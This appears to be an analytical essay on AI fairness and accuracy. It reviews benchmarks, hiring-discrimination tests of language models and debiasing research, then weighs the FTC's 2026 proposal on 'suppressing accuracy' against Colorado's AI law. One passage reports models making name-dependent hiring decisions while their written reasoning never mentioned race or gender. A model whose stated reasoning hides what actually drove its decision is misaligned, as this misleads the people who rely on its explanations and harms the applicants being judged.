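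The researchers then gave three of the larger models instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell most on the value questions, but some models also reversed correct factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither men nor women were. These reversals made the models less accurate, because the labour statistics still supported the original answers.

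One of these instructions was a poor fit for factual questions, though. It came from research on decisions about individuals and told the model to answer as if the question contained no protected characteristics. A model can't follow that instruction and also say which gender is more common in a job. The result shows only that a rule designed for loan or hiring decisions can do damage when a developer applies it to everything, not that debiasing makes models ignore facts.

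Wang and colleagues also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, and the tuned versions scored better on both measures. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. But if post-training generally taught models to deny differences between groups, the scores would probably have fallen.

Older methods that edit a model's internal representation of gender carry a similar risk. *GKnow* (2026) cites evidence that they can weaken a model's knowledge of facts about gender along with its stereotypes. It also describes methods that avoid this by protecting words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother".

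### Questions about values

A low score on the other four benchmarks doesn't mean a model is inaccurate. Someone who opposes affirmative action will reject the "right" answer to the recruitment question while agreeing on how many black and white people work in the profession. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the value questions. They left out the factual questions because a wrong answer might only mean that the model lacked the information. They suspected that models can recognize when groups call for different treatment but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. To test this, they had each model decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before answering.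 This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. When the models answered normally, six of the seven that the researchers could examine internally showed activity leaning toward equal treatment in more than 70 percent of the situations.

The evidence for hidden awareness is mixed. A model can raise its difference awareness score just by distinguishing between groups more often. Half of the questions call for different treatment, but Llama 3 8B chose "different" at least 98.9 percent of the time on every benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97 percent of the affirmative action questions and 11 percent of those on cultural appropriation. On two of the four benchmarks, giving the models the wrong answer to the first step had little effect on their final answers. Zhang and colleagues report both problems. Their instructions drew on two principles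 of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, so a higher score partly shows that models can follow a principle they are given.

Politics mixes facts and values more thoroughly. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for truthfulness could explain an earlier finding that fine-tuning moves language models to the left. They trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of everyday, scientific and encyclopedic facts. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

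To test simple explanations, the researchers removed political content from the datasets before training, though it made up only about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. They also trained a basic model that uses only short sequences of words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning statements merely shared a style. A shared style could explain the result for one dataset, which language models had written, but not for the other three, and the cause remains unknown.

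The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. A reward model that scores a true claim about the causes of climate change above a false one is working correctly, even if one party dislikes the true claim. No factual standard settles whether the death penalty is just. Showing that truthfulness training distorts a model would require separating factual claims from value judgments and finding that the model scores false claims above true ones. The statements could also be responsible for the lean, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides and may have written one more persuasively. Fulay and colleagues warn of the risks of using generated data.

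### Identical résumés

When a language model screens job applicants, nobody knows how the rejected ones would have performed. A researcher can still check for equal treatment by giving the model the same résumé twice with different names. Let f(x, n) be the model's decision about résumé x with name n. Equal treatment requires

f(x, n₁) = f(x, n₂),

and the equation contains no outcome, so there is no outcome label that could be biased.

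Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model considered 24,024 pairs of applicants for real US job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically white or typically black. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, called back white-named applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than black-named ones, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black-named applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured black-named applicants by 0.6 points, while GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or gender.

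Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the bias in the text and later produced results closer to neutral. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test any model before and after post-training, and a single 2023 model is weak evidence of a trend. Newer models also differ in pre-training text and size.

The gaps can be much larger in realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate, which nearly eliminated differences by race and gender in simple tests. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently favouring black and female candidates. Removing the diversity language from one company's description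 made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the name on a résumé changed the decision.

Other tests show that the direction of the bias depends on the question, so a single shift in favour of women can't explain the results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports Rozado's earlier finding that nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were more likely to hire them. But the same models recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar they recommended for men.

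If the right decision depends only on the résumé, some errors also show up in the name test. When a model accepts one applicant and rejects another who differs only in name, exactly one of those decisions is wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo split 1,396 pairs this way, so it made at least 1,396 errors in 48,048 decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, a later model, split 3,643 pairs, but its overall gap was only 3 points because the splits ran in both directions and partly cancelled out. A model with no gap could still make many decisions that depend on the name.

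Making a model give both applicants the same decision doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The change corrects one error if the shared decision is right and adds one if it is wrong. The name test can therefore prove unequal treatment, but it can't show whether a debiased model chooses better employees.

A preference for black-named applicants might be a correction if black workers had to overcome discrimination to earn the same résumé, because the résumé might then understate their ability (feature bias). The name test provides no evidence of this. To meet the four conditions for a correction, a developer would need outside evidence, such as the later job performance of people hired with similar résumés.

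Karvonen and Marks did measure one cost of enforcing equal treatment. They found the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the groups. If v is the model's internal activity, u is one of these directions (with length 1) and b is the midpoint, the edited activity is

v − (v · u − b) u.

The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points in every condition tested, and usually to less than 1 point. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others. The 3.7-point drop is a substantial loss of factual accuracy, but the small drops in other models show that such a loss isn't inevitable. An employer could also avoid it by using the edited model only to screen résumés.

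### Can post-training create unequal treatment?

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied how training on ratings affects equal treatment in one small model, a base version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from a public reward model. For this second step, they used pairs of questions that differed only in race or gender, selected so that the difference shouldn't affect the answer.

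The model became more helpful, but its answers to the paired questions grew further apart. The gap between groups in its yes-or-no decisions widened, and it did worse on questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmarks that call for equal treatment. The reward model contributed to this by giving identical answers higher scores when the question mentioned a white or male person. Standard reinforcement learning compares only answers to the same question, so it does not measure the growing difference between answers to the two versions.

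The most successful remedy compared the two versions directly. For example, when the model answered the same question about a woman and about a man, the researchers changed the gendered words in the answer about the man to fit the woman, then had the reward model score both as answers to the question about the woman. They also did the reverse. Any difference in score came from the content of the answers, and training discouraged it. This kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of the gap, but the model still treated groups less equally than before reinforcement learning. When the training also included questions for which race or gender matters, applying the remedy only to the other questions preserved the quality of those answers.

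Another method, which pushed the model to use the same words for both groups, did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly in open conversation, where the model added needless remarks about race or gender. Much of the evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice tests, so it can miss differences that users would notice.

The experiment used one small model with an unusual starting point and left out the fairness training that commercial developers add. Even so, it shows that training on ratings does not automatically favour minorities or women. Its reward model scored answers higher for white and male subjects, while most of the recent models in Gao and colleagues' hiring test favoured applicants with black-sounding names. The effect of post-training on equal treatment seems to depend on which answers the developer rewards.

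## What is claimed when a model is called "distorted"?

US federal policy on "distorted" models began with the models the government buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), quote the order's list of ideas it considers objectionable in a joint comment to the FTC. The list includes "critical race theory", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Companies that sell language models to the government can show they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. The groups concede that the order may be lawful, because a government can generally choose which speech to adopt through its purchases.

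Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, extended the argument to the private market. It directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) quotes this phrase in its announcement of the proposed policy statement. The phrase presupposes the point in dispute, that a model's outputs are truthful until someone alters them.

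### What the FTC proposed

The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, after a 2-0 vote. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the test the FTC has used since 1984, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The agency had already used this test against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, explains that the proposal extends the test to how companies design and optimize their models.

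The FTC reasons that AI companies advertise their products as aiming for the best possible answer and that consumers rely on that claim, so a company misleads them if it secretly trains its model to put another goal first. The FTC calls this "steering". One of its examples is a developer who trains a model to make up for supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. It also warns companies against putting "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy.

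The proposal does not cover hallucinations, the false statements a model makes because of its technical limits. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, warns that hallucinations may eventually become preventable and would then result from developers' design choices. The FTC distinguishes cases by the developer's purpose, not by the number of errors. Suppose one chatbot gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 because of its limits, and another gives 20, of which 10 are wrong because its developer wanted to promote a cause. The second chatbot is far more accurate, but only its developer would be at risk under the proposal. That makes sense for a rule about deception, but it means the rule is not a general standard of accuracy.

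A company may still pursue other goals if it discloses them. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further the model departs from what users expect. The proposal is therefore narrower than some critics suggest. In the summary reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC warns only that steering a model away from users' expectations "may deceive" them, whereas the National Consumer Law Center (2026) reads the proposal as treating any attempt to debias a model as a source of inaccuracy.

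The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposed FTC policy statement. Even a final version would only explain how the agency interprets existing law, without creating new duties.

### Colorado's law, before and after

The FTC's main example of state pressure is Colorado. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the state's two laws. The 2024 version gave companies a duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" when AI played a substantial part in decisions about, for example, jobs, loans and health care. Companies that used such systems also had to assess their effects and adopt a risk management policy.

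That law never took effect. In April 2026, the AI company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. The court paused enforcement without deciding who was right, and in May the legislature replaced the law. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and mostly requires disclosure. Companies must tell people before using automated tools for important decisions. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision can request the data, correct mistakes and ask for a human review. The new law drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and instead confirms that the state's existing discrimination laws apply.

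The FTC acknowledges these changes but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because liability for discrimination puts "pressure" on developers to "alter" what their models produce. This argument about incentives is plausible, since a cautious developer might equalize approval rates to avoid a lawsuit without checking whether the original predictions were right. But other parts of the law should improve accuracy. For example, if a lender has recorded someone else's missed payments in an applicant's file, the applicant has the right to correct it, which will give the model better information.

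### The separate policy on disparate impact

The FTC has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices that disproportionately harm a group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* concludes that neither Section 5 nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act authorizes the agency to bring them. The FTC will still bring lending cases that allege disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination.

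The FTC argues that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so the only reliable way for a business to avoid disparate-impact claims is to balance its results by race. A business can defend a policy by showing that the policy is necessary, but the FTC thinks this defence offers little protection in practice. The agency quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who objected to assuming that a racial disparity at an institution is "a product of that institution". The lending studies show that disparities can reflect real differences in recorded repayment.

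An institution can also create a disparity by accident, though, and investigators who search for intent will not find it. The health care algorithm that predicted cost is an example. Investigators comparing raw selection rates would have missed its fault too, because the algorithm already selected a larger share of black patients than of white patients. Disparities are useful evidence if investigators compare people with the same true need, but a gap in selection rates alone doesn't show who made a mistake.

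The FTC also objects to estimating people's race from their surnames and addresses, which investigators do when they have no racial data. Bakker and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They found that estimates based on ZIP codes had given a misleading picture of a credit score, though those estimates hid a racial difference instead of creating a false one.

The policy does not bind courts or states. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) points to a federal court in California that let disparate-impact claims proceed against Workday, which makes hiring software. The plaintiff had made more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's screening tools.

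### The argument in four premises

The case for calling an adjusted model "distorted" can be set out as follows:

1. Users expect accuracy.
2. The unadjusted output is the accurate one.
3. Avoiding unequal outcomes moves the output away from it.
4. A company that does this silently deceives its users.

If all four are true of a product, the FTC has a good argument. They are easier to judge for particular products: a credit score, a clinical score that selects patients for extra care, and a chatbot's answer.

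### Do users expect accuracy?

Much of the FTC's evidence is advertising. Anthropic describes its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI calls its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a finding that more than 90 percent of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them further. This figure, from a news article about Anthropic's research, is weak evidence. The National Consumer Law Center points out that the researchers could track only 11 of the 24 habits they associated with good use of AI, and that people may have checked answers outside the chat. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) adds that the data cover one company's system in a single week.

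Critics also cite polls. In one from 2026, 76 percent of Americans said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time. This reply is weaker than it seems, because the FTC claims only that users expect a system to aim at accuracy. Someone can distrust weather forecasts and still object if a forecaster changes one to please a sponsor. In another poll, 75 percent of adults supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. This shows people want fair treatment, but not that they would accept a hidden loss of accuracy to get it.

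The premise is strongest for the two scores, because a lender buys a credit score to learn how likely people are to repay, and a hospital uses a clinical score to learn who needs care. For a chatbot, whether the premise holds depends on the request. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, quotes the FTC as saying that truth and accuracy are "in many cases implicit objectives" of requests to AI systems. The qualifier "in many cases" is right, since a user who asks for a short story about a nurse hasn't asked for it to match labour statistics.

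### Is the unadjusted output the accurate one?

| Product | What the user wants to know | What the unadjusted output reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score used for a mortgage | Whether the applicant will repay the mortgage | Serious late payments on any account in the credit file |
| Clinical score used to offer extra care | How ill the patient is | The patient's medical costs, if the developer used cost as the label |
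| Chatbot's factual answer | What is true | What people have written, and which answers raters preferred |

For a credit score, the premise is often roughly true. Credit records are good evidence of missed payments, and in the American data black borrowers fell behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. A developer who raised black borrowers' scores to narrow the gap would therefore make the score worse at predicting missed payments. It is less certain that the score would also become worse at predicting mortgage default, because the records include unpaid phone and medical bills.

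A clinical score that uses cost as its label can predict spending well and still underestimate how ill black patients are. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation call accuracy "easy to understand" for AI used in medical diagnosis, where they think there is clear ground truth. Some diagnoses do have clear ground truth, but medical records can be wrong in ways that testing a model on the same records won't reveal.

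The three groups have a stronger argument about chatbots. They argue that no developer can make a useful chatbot without choosing which answers to encourage, so there is no unaltered version for the FTC to protect. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, similarly objects that a model before post-training reproduces patterns in text, including common mistakes. The groups also call the accuracy of a language model as a whole "incoherent", but they accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. That is enough to compare the accuracy of one answer before and after a change.

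The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, welcomes the proposal but gives another reason to doubt the premise. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that American language models rely too much on foreign state media, which publish a great deal and don't charge readers. If so, some unadjusted answers about international conflicts already lean toward propaganda, and developers could make them more accurate by giving those sources less weight.

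### Does avoiding unequal outcomes reduce accuracy?

In its proposal, the FTC charges that state laws may force models to produce "false results" to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. Whether this happens depends on how a developer reduces the difference in treatment or impact.

If the credit records are sound, a demographic parity adjustment will usually make predictions worse, as the single-threshold argument shows. But a lender can also reduce the gap in approval rates between groups by collecting better information, such as rent payments for people with thin credit files, and this can raise both approvals and accuracy.

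Changing the clinical score's label from cost to a measure of health makes its predictions match illness more closely and increases the number of black patients enrolled. Other medical changes fit the FTC's premise better. For example, the creatinine formula for kidney function became slightly less accurate overall when researchers refitted it without race.

Suppose a user asks the chatbot what share of nurses are women. If the developer has trained it to answer "half" because an even split seems fairer, it will give a false answer, and "distorted" is a reasonable description. If the user asks for a story and the chatbot invents a male nurse, it has not misstated any fact.

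The FTC's phrase about "historical injustices" in the facts conflates two things. An injustice can be part of the facts. If a bank once refused to lend in a neighbourhood, a chatbot that denies this is wrong, even if its developer meant well. An injustice can also make a record false, as when doctors missed an illness in patients they rarely tested. A developer who corrects that record makes the data match the facts.

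Lenders may find it hard to tell which changes the FTC would accept. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) advises them to consider whether their bias testing and output adjustments could count as "suppressing accuracy". Testing alone can't suppress accuracy, because it leaves every output unchanged. If the proposal discouraged testing, lenders would be less likely to discover that they had measured the wrong outcome.

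### Does silence deceive?

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants each have a 12 percent risk of default, and a lender loses money if the risk is above 10 percent. A developer who wants more of them to get loans reports the risk as 9 percent. The lender approves them all, expecting 90 defaults, and gets about 120. The FTC's argument works here because the lender bought an estimate of risk, the developer secretly changed it, and the change cost the lender money.

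Now suppose the developer reports 12 percent, and the lender approves the same people anyway to widen access to credit. Just as many borrowers default, but nobody has misled the lender about the risk. A score is a statement that can be true or false, and an approval is an action based on it. Changing the approval threshold can make decisions less profitable or less accurate without making the score false.

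The ACLU argues that discrimination in hiring or lending is conduct, so a law against it doesn't compel "false results" any more than a law against outdoor fires does. This is a sensible answer when the law governs the decision, but it doesn't cover a developer who changes the reported probability to avoid liability, because the user then receives a false estimate.

Silence about a correction is different. If a developer replaces a cost label with a health label and the clinical score becomes better at finding sick patients, a promise of accuracy remains true, though the developer could still deceive hospitals by claiming to have made no changes. The FTC's reasoning can even count against an unadjusted model. A company that sold a prediction of medical cost as a measure of medical need would mislead hospitals without having adjusted anything.

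A loss of accuracy can also be disclosed. The paper that introduced the 2021 kidney formulas reported error rates with and without race, so doctors could see how the change would affect accuracy. Under the FTC's own theory, such disclosure counts against calling the change deceptive.

Deciding what a company should disclose is harder. The digital rights groups object that the FTC would make companies announce that they had put an ideology ahead of accuracy. Besides the free-speech problem, such a statement would be false whenever the adjustment had corrected an error. The groups prefer factual disclosures, such as a chatbot's system prompt or a "model card", a short document of technical information about a model. For a credit or clinical score, the most useful facts would be the outcome the model predicts, the adjustment the developer made and the results of testing the model with and without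 that adjustment. A lender could use these facts to judge whether to call the model "distorted".

### Does removing bias make systems more accurate?

The critics' main empirical claim is as broad as the one they oppose. The National Consumer Law Center writes that testing and evaluation, "including debiasing", make systems more accurate. Testing can reveal an error, but correcting it requires changing the system, and some changes make it worse. When Lenders trained models on guesses about exam results that were known to be biased, two debiasing methods still reduced accuracy on the real results. When the labels are sound, a fairness constraint can at best leave the most accurate rule unchanged.

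The center correctly lists several causes of inaccurate predictions, including unrepresentative data, biased labels and badly defined outcomes. Its examples of harm are less relevant. It cites a legal challenge to Redfin, a property company that allegedly offered no marketing service for homes below a minimum price, which excluded some communities of colour. The policy may have been discriminatory, but it did not predict anything, so it provides no evidence about accuracy.

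The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other attorneys general say that changes made to comply with discrimination laws do not reduce accuracy, and that the FTC has not explained how they could. But under the single-threshold argument, they could if a lender's estimates are correct and it equalizes approval rates. The attorneys general's example of genetic risk scores is stronger. These scores work less well for patients who are not white because most of the data come from white people. More representative data should make the scores both fairer and more accurate, but this supports improving the data, not every adjustment.

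The ACLU claims more carefully that civil rights laws help make outputs more accurate by requiring companies to consider fairness. It describes a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. If LinkedIn wanted to identify the most qualified candidates, job-hunting activity was a poor proxy, and correcting for it should help. But if LinkedIn wanted to predict who would reply to a recruiter, the same correction could make the predictions worse.

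The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that consumers expect companies to obey discrimination laws, and that state fair housing laws have coexisted with the FTC Act for years. These arguments don't rely on a claim about accuracy, so they could succeed even if some fairness adjustments make models less accurate.

### Who supports the proposal?

FDD's comment is the most favourable of these. FDD calls the proposal "an important step" and mainly asks the FTC to make companies disclose their reliance on hostile governments' media. The comment does not discuss whether debiasing reduces accuracy.

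Free-market groups support parts of the proposal. The Cato Institute agrees that state AI laws raise free-speech problems but urges the FTC to limit its own use of Section 5. The International Center for Law & Economics agrees that AI companies are generally subject to the FTC Act but warns against excessive state and federal regulation. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the agency's concern about a patchwork of state laws but opposes federal "algorithmic speech policing." It cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related bills, most in the states.

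These groups object to state laws mainly on grounds of cost and free speech. A patchwork of rules could be expensive for developers even if every rule made models more accurate, so the cost objection is not evidence that fairness adjustments distort models.

### What accuracy can't settle

Whether a change made a model worse at predicting its target is an empirical question, separate from the legal question of whether the FTC can act on the answer. For example, a parity adjustment to sound credit scores would make them less accurate even if a court rejected the FTC's theory on free-speech grounds.

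The FTC argues that Section 5 overrides a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. The National Fair Housing Alliance explains that the two laws can conflict if a company is unable to obey both, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The FTC's own offer of disclosure weakens the case for the first kind of conflict, because a company that can follow Colorado's law and tell its users what it has done can obey both laws. On the second, the alliance cites a federal court decision that state laws on deceptive practices stand unless they conflict with an express FTC rule, and a policy statement is not a rule.

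Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation raise the free-speech objection by imagining a similar policy for newspapers, in which a federal agency would decide which papers had put ideology ahead of accuracy and make them carry a disclaimer. The comparison is strongest for a chatbot's answers about politics and weaker for a credit score that a company sells to lenders with a specific claim about how well it predicts default.

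Decision makers also weigh some errors more heavily than others instead of simply maximizing accuracy. Of the 1,000 applicants with a 12 percent risk of default, about 880 would repay, so approving everyone would produce about 880 correct decisions and rejecting everyone only about 120. A lender that breaks even at 10 percent will still reject them all, because it loses as much on one default as it gains from nine repaid loans. It has chosen profit over the number of correct decisions, and few people would call its decisions distorted. A hospital makes a similar choice when it accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one cancer.

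Federal law also gives up some accuracy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, though calculations by Bakker and colleagues imply that a credit score that used race could predict missed payments better. One can defend the ban on the ground of equal treatment, but not on the ground that lenders should always use the most accurate prediction.
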